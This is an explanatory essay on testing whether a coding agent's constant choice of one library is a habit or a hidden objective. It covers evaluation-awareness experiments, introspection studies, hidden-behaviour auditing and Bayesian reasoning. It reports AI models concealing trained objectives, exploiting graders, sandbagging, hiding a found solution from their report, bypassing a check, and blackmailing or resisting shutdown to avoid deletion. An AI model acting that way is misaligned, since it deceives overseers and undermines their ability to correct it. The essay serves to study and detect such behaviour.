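Simulated deployment seems well suited to measuring habits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That limit hardly matters for a habit like using a particular library in most programs.

However, a difference between the rate of imports in simulated use and the rate on a conventional test would not show that observation caused it. The two sets of tasks also differ in subject, difficulty and format, and any of these could change which library a model tends to use. A better experiment would start with the realistic conversations and change only the signs of observation.

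### A sound experiment on a habit

A tester could take several hundred real requests that don't specify which library to use and run each one under different opening instructions. One instruction would say that evaluators will review the session, and another would say that this is not an evaluation and nobody will review it. Others would add neutral text of the same length and formality, such as the name of the office that sent the request. The files, tools and request would stay the same.

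Each kind of instruction needs several wordings, because small changes can have large effects. When Kroiz and colleagues asked the type-hint organism to "determine STATE" (evaluation or deployment) before answering, its use of type hints rose by 17 percentage points more than when they asked it to think carefully about the same question.

The tester also has to check that the instruction changed the model's belief about being observed. On exam questions, telling the § organism that it was deployed lowered its rate of § only from 99.7% to 98.3%, which could make the sign look independent of observation. Telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to 0.1%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can also be under evaluation, so the first instruction may never have changed the model's belief.

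The organism's behavior also depends on the kind of task. On two collections of tool-use tasks, it wrote § in only 6.3% and 0.4% of answers, even when told it was being evaluated. The researchers attribute this to the difference between these tasks and its training examples. A test of a coding agent could give a null result for the same reason, so the tester would need to check whether the agent believed it was being observed on the coding tasks themselves, for instance by questioning copies of the model afterwards.

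Let R_w be the share of programs that import A when the model believes someone is watching, and R_u the share when it believes nobody is. The gap between R_w and R_u counts as an effect of observation only if it is clearly larger than the gaps among the neutral versions. With 500 independent programs per version and a rate near 90%, chance alone will often produce differences of up to about 4 percentage points. Suppose R_w is 78% and R_u is 90%. If a neutral instruction in the style of an official memo also gives 78%, formality is a better explanation than concealment.

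Researchers can avoid changing the wording by *steering*, which means adding a direction associated with evaluation to the model's activations while it works, or subtracting it. Donnelly and colleagues raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8% in this way, and lowered it to 0.2% by steering towards deployment. But a direction can change more than the intended belief. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a direction based on the contrast between fiction and reality changed both evaluation awareness and harmfulness in Kimi-K2.5. A neutral comparison would therefore be to steer by an equal amount in unrelated directions.

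Even if the agent imports A less often when it believes someone is watching, and neutral changes have no such effect, it may only be giving evaluators what it thinks they like. To test for concealment, the tester has to give the model something to hide. Half of the runs could include a company rule against libraries with ties to a hosting service, which would exclude A but not B. Independently, half could include a statement that reviewers will check every import. The table shows what different models would do.

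| What governs the choice | No rule, no check | No rule, check | Rule, no check | Rule, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit that ignores the rule | A | A | A | A |
| Habit that yields to instructions | A | A | B | B |
| Habit that changes in formal settings | A | B | A | B |
| Objective of getting V used, hidden when necessary | A | A | A | B |

Only the model with the hidden objective obeys the rule when somebody checks but breaks it otherwise. A model could also show this pattern because it learned to follow instructions more strictly in anything that resembles a test, or because its objective is to win the reviewers' approval and has nothing to do with V. To find out whether V matters, the tester could move V's service from A to B, as in a swap test, and repeat the runs without a check.

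Once the rule is added, the choice is also no longer open, because the instructions now favour B. This limits what observation can reveal about open choices in general. When nobody minds which library the agent uses, an agent with a hidden objective has no reason to behave differently under observation. With a rule in place, the experiment measures whether the agent breaks rules in secret, which is worth knowing but doesn't explain why it picked A when it was free to choose.

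Testing for verbosity would need extra care. Exam questions often demand a short final answer, so a model may write less in a test for that reason alone. Reasoning about being tested may also add to the model's total word count, so the tester should count only the words in the final answer.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on library choice, verbosity or any other ordinary habit. Twist and colleagues varied how their prompts described the library requirement, but not whether the models believed they were being observed. The closest result is a by-product of the work on type hints. The original Nemotron model, which had received none of the special training, used type hints in 11% to 12% of its answers whether the prompt described an evaluation or a deployment, as one would expect of a habit that doesn't depend on observation. But the model hardly ever mentioned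 evaluation in its reasoning, and without a separate check of its beliefs, we can't tell whether the prompts made it think about being observed.

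## Can the model's own account or its internal workings settle the question?

Swap tests and implanted beliefs take a lot of work. Asking the agent why it always imports library A, or looking for the reason in its activations, would be much quicker. Researchers have tried both on models with known traits. They can often find out what a model tends to do, but it is harder to tell whether the tendency serves an objective.

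### What a model could know about its own habits

An agent that has imported A in five hundred programs usually remembers none of them, because each job starts afresh. So to say how often it uses A, it may rely on what it has learned from text about how AI models usually write code, or it may predict what it would do if given such a job now. Training may also have stored the preference in a form the model can use when it describes itself.

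In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report *faithful* if it matches the model's behaviour, and *grounded* if the process behind the behaviour also causes the report. They count a report as introspection only if it is both. If a model has read that AI models prefer pandas and therefore claims to prefer them, it may well be right, but it isn't introspecting.

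Much of what models say about themselves seems to be of this kind. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models had only a description of the situations, their predictions hardly correlated with what they did (0.04 on average). Their predictions about AI assistants in general matched their own behaviour better (0.16). When the models saw the exact test questions, these correlations rose to 0.24 and 0.28, but the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's behaviour (0.35). Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

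The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. For harmful behaviours, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text but have no record of their own tendencies. A model computes its next word from the current context, but a rate such as "A in 95% of programs" describes its behaviour across many contexts and need not be represented in any one of them. Finetuning a model on records of its behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before finetuning.

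A question about a habit that most models share is therefore a poor test of self-knowledge. Almost any model would be right to say it favours Python. It would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge if Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that it would use PyTorch for a deep learning project and Llama 3.2 predicted that it would use TensorFlow, because a general picture of AI assistants can't produce both answers.

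### When models describe themselves correctly

Models are better at describing some traits that researchers have trained into them. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that finetuned models can describe such traits without being trained to do so. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the simplest possible kind, is enough to produce this effect.

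Plunkett and colleagues tested this quantitatively in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products on behalf of invented characters, each with randomly assigned weights for features such as price. The models saw only the choices, yet they could report the weights fairly accurately. Further training in reporting weights also improved their reports about new characters, whose preferences the models had to make up themselves. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

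Atkinson and colleagues used the same task to find out when such reports become accurate. Each character had five weights, and a product's value to that character was the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching weight. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on choices for 100 characters, but never on reports.

| | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's choices with the character's weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
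| Correlation of the model's reports with its own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

So the model had learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. Smaller Qwen3 models eventually chose about as well, but never became good at describing their choices. An agent that gives a wrong account of its imports may therefore just have a habit it can't describe, and may not be hiding anything.

Atkinson and colleagues also found a difference inside the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, one faithful and one unfaithful in each pair, and measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. This suggests that the faithful reports were grounded in the process behind the choices, and researchers can check this without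 reading the reports. But the result applies to implanted preferences in one narrow task, and nobody has yet used the method on a habit that arose in ordinary training.

Even a grounded report may not show whether a model is acting out of habit or pursuing a hidden objective. A model that reports "I give price a weight of 0.3" describes how it chooses, but not what the choice is for. An agent that imports A out of habit and one that imports it to help vendor V could both truthfully report that they nearly always use A.

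### Reasons invented afterwards

If asked why it imported A, the agent might answer that A is well documented and widely used, which is true whatever caused the import. Programmers have written thousands of such justifications, and a model can produce one without using any information about how it made its own choice. Models' advice about libraries often differs from the code they write.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that people too often invent explanations of their own behaviour. They argue that a report counts as introspection only if it depends on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal. The answer about documentation fails this test, because anyone who read the request could have given it.

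Even self-reports that seem accurate can be misleading. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open-weight models and included trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in those trials too. They may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

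A model's written reasoning can also contain a rationalisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a coding agent that found the finished solution to its task in the project's history. The agent used the solution without mentioning it in its final report, and justified one choice partly by saying that it gave "a reasonably concise name". Anthropic decoded the model's activations at that point with a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a tool that translates them into short descriptions. The resulting description was of reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. NLAs sometimes invent things, and this single case shows only that such rationalisation can happen, not how often it does.

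A model's reasoning can also leave out the grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39% to 42%. So in at least some transcripts, the checkpoints acted to suit the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning.

### How well can an investigator find a hidden trait?

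Such methods are easier to judge when the right answer is known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each. They made four versions for each behaviour using different training methods, for a total of 56 models. Some behaviours are visible habits, such as flattering the user. Others sound more like aims, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

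An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged at least one guess to be right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This measure is generous because wrong guesses were not penalised. If each successful run contained one right guess, only about 6% of the guesses made with the best tool were right.

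Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user were easy to find because they appear in ordinary answers. Suppose a behaviour shows up in a share s of conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in k conversations is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

In five conversations, the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is 97% if it appears half the time, but only 5% if it appears in one conversation in a hundred. One AuditBench behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An investigator who never claims to work there won't see it, however many questions they ask. Importing A in every program is easy to detect, since anyone can count the imports.

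The best tool had the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, while a helper model supplied many different openings. It worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because continuing a text resembles the way those models were trained. The gains were modest on models that had learned from example conversations. A habit learned from ordinary code may not come with documents describing it, so the 58.0% may be too high for such habits.

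Tools that read or alter activations did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained more thoroughly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

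These tools could still supply a useful lead. Using ordinary chat, the agent detected one version of the model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, revealed features related to AI governance. This led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With each of two text-based tools, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the features pointed to the right subject, competitive programming, but the agent failed to guess that the model wrote the expected test answers directly into its code.

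### Finding a behaviour does not explain it

A successful run of AuditBench shows that the agent found a behaviour, but not whether the behaviour serves an objective. Half of the models with the secret loyalty learned it from conversations in which another model acted it out. They might have learned to work out what benefits Russia and argue for it, or they might equally have learned to express certain opinions on certain subjects. The agent would succeed in either case by guessing that the model favours Russia in policy discussions.

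A swap test could tell these apart, for example by presenting the model with an invented situation in which the policy that usually benefits Russia would harm it. AuditBench's scoring doesn't require such a test. In the benchmark's description of another behaviour, the model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it, but that phrase describes the trait the researchers set out to instil and isn't based on a test of what governs the model's choices.

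A study of trained self-report shows how much behaviours and objectives can differ. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one LoRA adapter that made each copy describe its own. When they attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, the investigating agent succeeded in 59% of runs. They reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the advantage may be very small.

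Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a model organism that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. The organism had 52 behaviours that served this objective. It admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but it never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. It had never been directly trained on one of the 16, which suggests that it had acquired something more general than a list of habits. Three of four human teams had, however, discovered the objective in an auditing game with an earlier version of this organism.

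The adapter also produces false claims, especially about behaviours like those in its training. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperform on tests claimed to do so in 33.0% of their answers, but models that don't made similar claims in 15.8% of theirs. Such a claim is therefore only about twice as likely when it is true. If an adapter made the coding agent confess to promoting V, investigators would need to know how often it produces the same confession in models that merely have a habit.

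### Signs of the grader in a model's activations

Reading a model's activations doesn't depend on what the model is willing or able to say. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for signs that the model was thinking about how it would be graded. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning, picked fifty random tokens from the model's text in each, and used an NLA to translate the activations at those tokens into descriptions. Another model then judged whether the descriptions were about a grader.

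In about 5% of episodes, the activations showed grader awareness even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts did mention grading, the awareness looked "exploitative", meaning the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

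A short calculation shows why the 5% is hard to interpret. Suppose that every episode contained signs of grader awareness, but only at one token in a thousand. Fifty random tokens would then include at least one such token in

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of episodes. But the result would be the same if the model never thought about graders and the method raised a false alarm at one token in a thousand. Anthropic has some confidence from other experiments that the signs aren't just inventions of the NLA, but even a low rate of false alarms would matter here.

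Anthropic studied the same phenomenon in more detail in a version of Claude Fable 5 that may not be representative of the released one. Grader awareness was common in coding tasks where the model could easily exploit a model-based grader, and it grew during training. Probes built from contrasting prompts agreed with the NLA, but sparse autoencoders failed to detect grader awareness, which shows that a representation can be present even when one tool fails to detect it.

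Anthropic then looked at three habits in how the model presented its code: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and saying that it had followed the user's instructions. These are close to the everyday habits users notice. When the researchers steered the model away from grader awareness, all three habits became less frequent and the model's reward for its behaviour on these tasks fell. The content of its solutions didn't seem to change much.

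### Why changing the activations shows more than reading them

A correlation between grader awareness and these habits would have been much weaker evidence. A task's format might make a model think about graders and also trigger phrases that had earned reward on similar tasks. The awareness and the habits would then appear together even if neither affected the other. Steering keeps the task the same and changes only the activations, so if the habit becomes rarer, something in the altered activations was helping to cause it.

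That something might not be the grader, because any large enough change to a model's activations can disturb its behaviour. In a similar experiment on Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that even directions built from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, had some of the same effects as the directions under study. For Fable 5, Anthropic used weaker steering that hardly affected output quality. The reward also fell most with the direction most specific to exploiting a grader, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

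When Anthropic rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became rarer but grader awareness fell only modestly, so grader awareness was evidently not the only cause.

More basically, grader awareness may work as a cue for a habit. During training, the model might have learned to add reassuring phrases whenever it represents a grader, much as someone might straighten their tie on seeing a camera. An objective of pleasing the grader would also depend on how the model represents the grader's preferences.

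Researchers could separate the two by combining steering with implanted beliefs. They would convince one copy of the model that graders like hedging and another that graders dislike it, then suppress grader awareness in both.

| What governs the hedging | Belief that graders like it | Belief that graders dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit triggered by thinking of a grader | Suppression reduces hedging | Suppression reduces hedging |
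| Objective of pleasing the grader | Suppression reduces hedging | Suppression increases hedging |

Anthropic's result fits the first column, where both explanations predict the same thing. The second column would be decisive if the copy had really adopted the new belief and there was still some hedging to measure.

### What an internal sign of an objective would have to contain

For the coding agent, the activations would first have to represent a result, such as V gaining a customer. A representation of V's name isn't enough, because a model may represent V whenever A appears. The representation of the result should change when researchers add to the prompt that A no longer leads to V, even though both names are still there.

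The model would also have to compare the options by this result. Let r_A and r_B be the probabilities, as represented in its activations, that A and B lead to V. Suppose its choice follows

log-odds of A = b + w(r_A − r_B),

where b is the strength of its habit and w the weight of the objective. A model with b = 3 and w = 0 imports A about 95% of the time whatever it expects to happen. A model with b = 0 and w = 3 also does so when A leads to V and B doesn't, so the two look the same from outside.

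Finally, the comparison would have to cause the choice. If researchers swapped r_A and r_B inside the network without changing the prompt, the second model's use of A should fall to about 5%, while the first model's should stay at 95%. They would also need a control with unrelated changes of the same size. Researchers can run these checks without settling whether the model "really" has a single correct goal, which philosophical critics of such probing doubt.

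Existing methods can do parts of this. The maze experiments showed that a model's moves depend on activations that carry the positions of the agent and the goal, but the prompt had specified the goal. Atkinson and colleagues' models chose between products by weighing their features, and some of the same internal parts supported both the choices and the reports. But the researchers had implanted those preferences, and the features were properties of the products, not results that the models were trying to bring about.

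Nobody appears to have shown all three things for an everyday habit such as hedging, verbosity or the choice of a library. The Fable 5 experiment comes closest, because it found a representation that helped cause the habit. But it didn't show that the model predicted how a grader would score different phrasings and chose between them on that basis.

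## How would one judge a coding agent that always picks the same library?

Suppose the company that runs the shop owner's coding agent notices the five hundred imports of library A and asks a tester to find out whether the agent is trying to win customers for vendor V. All the figures about this agent are invented to illustrate the reasoning, so they are not estimates of how common hidden objectives are in real models.

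### Predictions before tests

The tester should write down what each explanation predicts before running any test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why, using attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to sign. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as evidence of language, but nobody had worked out how often such pairs would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later found, from recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming in AI often repeats these mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes and lacking a *null hypothesis*, a mundane explanation that the results would have to rule out. The null hypothesis for the coding agent is that it picks the same library out of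 habit.

The table shows what the agent should do in each test, provided it can write working programs with B and has noticed what changed.

| Explanation | Swap: B now leads to V, A doesn't | Cost: A needs extra code | Belief: graders prefer B | Observation: signs that someone is watching | Instruction: "use B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A | Accepts the same cost wherever A leads | A | A, unless the signs resemble text where B is common | B |
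| Past reward | A | Accepts the same cost wherever A leads | A | A, unless training rewarded B in similar settings | B |
| Grader belief | A | Accepts more cost while it believes graders prefer A | B | A, perhaps more often | B, if it believes graders reward obedience |
| Wanted result (V gains customers) | B | Accepts more cost only where A leads to V | A | A, or B if it expects someone to object | B, but it may promote V elsewhere |

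Frequency and past reward predict nearly the same results in all these tests, so the tests can't separate the two explanations. Distinguishing them would require training records, like the ones OpenAI searched for references to goblins.

The plain instruction is a weak test of motive, because an agent could obey it under any of the four explanations. A clear instruction is a better test when a model seems to be defying its instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, as if it wanted to survive. The model's reasoning showed that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority. The shop owner's request contains no such conflict. It would be worth investigating if the agent kept importing A after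 being told to use B, but a habit can also override an instruction now and then. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested still replaced a user's service after being told to keep it.

### Why five hundred identical choices decide nothing

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / Σ P(E | H′) · P(H′),

where the sum runs over all the explanations under consideration. P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of H before the evidence. Suppose the tester's priors are 60% for frequency, 30% for past reward, 9% for grader belief and 1% for the wanted result. If each explanation gives a 99% chance that any one program imports A, each gives the whole run a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This factor appears in every term, so it cancels, and the wanted result is still at 1%. Five thousand programs would leave it there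 too.

The run does rule out the agent having no preference, since random choice would almost never produce it. It could also favour one of the four explanations if their predicted rates differed slightly. If the predicted rate were 99.5% under the wanted-result explanation and 99% under the other three, five hundred imports of the same library would multiply the odds of the wanted-result explanation by about 12. But nobody can predict these rates to within half a percentage point, so a tester who relied on this difference would be guessing.

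### What a swap test adds

The tester now takes 20 requests and edits each project's documentation so that B leads to V and A doesn't. Documentation that discusses B makes B more likely to appear in the code, so an agent may pick B even if it only has a habit of picking A. An agent with the objective may also overlook the change and stay with A. To measure these effects, the tester trains two model organisms, one with the habit and one with the objective. The one with the habit picks B in 40% of trials, and the one with the objective picks B in 60%. The agent being tested picks B for 14 of the 20 requests.

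The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of this result under the objective divided by its probability under the habit:

(0.6¹⁴ · 0.4⁶) / (0.4¹⁴ · 0.6⁶) = 1.5⁸ ≈ 26.

Each trial that goes towards V multiplies the odds of an objective by 1.5, and each one that doesn't divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Here that difference is eight, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into about 26 to 99, a probability of 21%.

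Habit remains four times as likely despite evidence this strong because far more agents lack the objective than have it. If 10 of 1,000 such agents had the objective, about 1.2 of those 10 would score exactly 14, and so would about 4.8 of the other 990.

More trials would help, but slowly. To raise the probability that the agent has the objective to 95%, trials towards V would have to outnumber the others by 19. An agent with the objective would need about 95 trials on average to reach that margin. A test that separated the two organisms more sharply would need fewer trials. If they had picked V's library in 5% and 95% of trials, two trials towards V would have raised the probability from 1% to 78%.

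The calculation also considers only two explanations, and it can't assign any probability to one that the tester hasn't thought of. For example, the agent might write down whichever library the documentation mentions next to V's name. If such an agent picked B 70% of the time, a result of 14 out of 20 would be about one and a half times as likely under this copying habit as under the objective. If the tester gives the copying habit a prior of 5%, taken from the ordinary habit's share, its posterior probability is 62%, while the objective's is only 8%.

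### Related prompts

The likelihood ratio of 26 assumes that the 20 trials are independent. If they were instead ten requests, each run twice, and the two runs always agreed, the tester would effectively have seen 7 out of 10. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5⁴ ≈ 5, and the probability of an objective would be 5% instead of 21%. Repeated runs rarely agree perfectly, so the true figure would usually lie between these two.

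Catal and colleagues faced this problem because they had each model answer every prompt five times. They estimated their uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws random samples from the original data and measures how much the result varies. They sampled all five answers to a prompt, or all the files in a repository, as one unit so that related outputs didn't count as separate evidence. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, recommends the same treatment for repeated answers to one question.

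Different tests can also share a source of error. If the swap test gives a likelihood ratio of 26 and a cost test gives 10, the tester can multiply them to get 260 only if the tests could not have gone wrong for the same reason. Both would be misleading if, for example, the agent had misread the same page of documentation each time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about whole safety assessments, arguing that independent pieces of evidence are easy to combine but that a large body of AI-produced research may contain correlations that are hard to spot.

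### Screening a thousand habits

So far the tester has started from one suspicion, but a company might instead screen every regularity it can find in the agent's work, from libraries to variable names. If it tests 1,000 habits with a false positive rate of 5% and none of them serves an objective, it will flag about 50 by chance. Even if ten of the 1,000 did serve an objective and the screen caught eight, only 8 of about 58 flags would be correct.

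Comparing several models also multiplies the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For 13 models that is 78 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about four false findings on average if the models did not differ.

Holm's method, one of two common corrections, sorts the results by *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. With 1,000 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/1,000, the next below 0.05/999, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false flag to at most 5%. An agent with the habit would score 14 or more out of 20 with a probability of 0.65%, which would look convincing if only one habit were tested but is far above the 0.005% threshold for the smallest of 1,000 p-values. The agent would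 have to score at least 17 to meet that threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Catal and colleagues used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of flags that are false. If the limit is 5%, the tester finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/1,000, and flags the k results with the smallest p-values. This suits a first screen, because a false flag only leads to another test. Repeating the test on new requests would by itself remove most of the errors, since only two or three of 50 chance findings would pass a second time.

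Either correction works only if it covers every test the company ran, so *evalci* corrects across all comparisons, not just the ones a user chooses to report.

### Where should the prior come from?

The conclusion depends heavily on the 1% prior. Given the same 14 out of 20, a prior of 0.1% would rise to 2.5%, one of 10% to 74%, and one of 50% to 96%.

The record of similar alarms is one argument for a low prior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model's misbehaviour, lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when they threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. In another, Kimi K2 Thinking kept copying test answers into a prompt it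 was supposed to improve, but stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

These cases justify caution, but they can't be used to estimate how common hidden objectives are, because they were selected for the essay to make this point. They also involve dramatic behaviour in unusual settings. Hidden objectives are presumably even rarer behind something as ordinary as a library import.

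Parsimony is another argument. Summerfield and colleagues recall a principle from animal research that one shouldn't attribute behaviour to complex thought if a simpler explanation is available. For a single library, habit is clearly simpler. Habit is less clearly the simpler explanation for an agent whose hundreds of choices all benefit V, since one objective might explain them without hundreds of separate habits.

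A tester could also try to start from a neutral prior. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers what a model is optimising from pairs of its outputs, and its prior gives no feature more weight than any other. It produces a range of plausible objectives instead of a single answer, which shows the remaining ambiguity. But a neutral prior is harder to define for a list of explanations. If each of the four explanations had a prior of 25%, the wanted result would reach about 90% after the swap test, assuming the other three all predicted 40%. If the tester split frequency into "common in tutorials" and "common in business code", the prior for the wanted result would fall to 20%, even though the agent had not changed.

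The priors for the two kinds of objective should also differ, because researchers have found reward-seeking on coding tasks in training checkpoints of a real model, but nobody has shown that a model picks libraries to enrich a vendor. It is probably best to publish the likelihood ratio separately from the prior, so that readers who disagree with the 1% figure can still use the test.

### The cost of being wrong

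A 21% chance of a hidden objective can be enough for one response and too little for another. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm and L the cost of failing to act on a real objective. If P is the probability of an objective, acting is worthwhile when

P > C / (C + L).

Suppose L is 50. Another week of testing costs 1, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. Withdrawing the agent from all customers costs 100, so it is worthwhile only above 67%. At 21%, the tester should keep testing and leave the agent in use.

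Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise match the evidence to the action. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what effects this has, and why it does it. The five hundred imports are evidence of what the agent does, which can justify monitoring and further study. Evidence that customers become dependent on V would strengthen the case for restricting the agent, whether or not it has an objective. A claim that the agent is *trying* to help V needs causal evidence, which a swap test can provide.

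Gupta and colleagues take seriously the objection that waiting for better evidence can be dangerous. People used calls for more evidence to delay regulating tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They reply that one may act on uncertain evidence but shouldn't describe it as settled. The tester can therefore recommend precautions against a hidden objective while reporting that the agent probably doesn't have one.

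False alarms also do harm that is easy to leave out of C. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that sensational reports make later, real cases less credible, and that a flood of false alarms would make careful investigation impossible because each case takes so much work. Mistaking a deliberate act for confusion, on the other hand, can lead to the wrong remedy. If an agent deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a simple filter that asks the user before destructive actions may be enough, but an agent that deleted the code on purpose would look for a way around the filter.

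### A verdict that depends on the setting

The tester then gives the agent 40 new, unrelated requests. The documentation always mentions V next to B, but in half of the projects it also states that B doesn't work with V's service. The agent picks B in 13 of the 20 projects where B works with the service and in 12 of the 20 where it doesn't. Suppose an agent with the copying habit would pick B 60% of the time in both groups, while one with the objective would pick it 60% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. The second group's result alone then favours copying by about 2,000 to 1, so the agent was responding to V's name in the documentation rather than trying to benefit V.

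The remaining possibility is that the agent picks A because it believes graders prefer it. To check this, the tester gives two copies of the agent opposite beliefs about what graders and users prefer, and measures how often each copy imports A.

| Kind of job | Graders prefer A, users prefer B | Graders prefer B, users prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Short scripts | 94% | 93% |
| Long jobs with visible tests | 96% | 41% |
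| Average | 95% | 67% |

In short scripts, the agent seems to import library A out of habit, but in long jobs with visible tests, it largely picks whichever library the grader favors. Averaging the results would suggest that the agent moderately seeks reward in every setting, which describes neither kind of job, so the tester should give a separate verdict for each.

A real investigation had a similarly mixed result. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software project and commit a small file, but errors already in the project blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check in a way that broke its instructions, often remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. If it was avoiding effort, workarounds should become rarer as the number of errors fell, and they did. If it also knew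 that the user would object, it might try to hide the workaround. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, but it didn't choose a narrower review more often after using a workaround.

They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. They added that the model might have misunderstood the review question or suspected it was being tested. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same behaviour, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence because nobody knows the true motive. There may not always be a single motive. According to the essay, one part of a network could drive an action while another part represents it as wrong.

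### What to do about each verdict

If importing A is a habit and harms nobody, the company can leave it alone. The company should check again if circumstances change, for instance if V starts charging for something that A's users need.

If a customer would rather have B, the simplest remedy is to tell the agent to use B. The instruction can go in a project instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which many coding agents read. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents follow the instructions in such files well, and recommends including only requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't already cover. The instruction applies only to that project and doesn't change the agent's preference.

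If a habit affects many customers, the developer should correct the training signal, as OpenAI did with the goblins. This is less certain to work for the long jobs, where the agent's choice depends on its beliefs about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns that training against an unwanted behaviour may only teach such a model that graders dislike it in that setting. The tester should therefore repeat the belief test after retraining, on jobs unlike those used in training.

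If the evidence had still pointed to V, the right response would have been to investigate further. Telling the agent to use B would have hidden the problem without fixing it, because the agent would have kept promoting V through its choice of database or its advice to customers.

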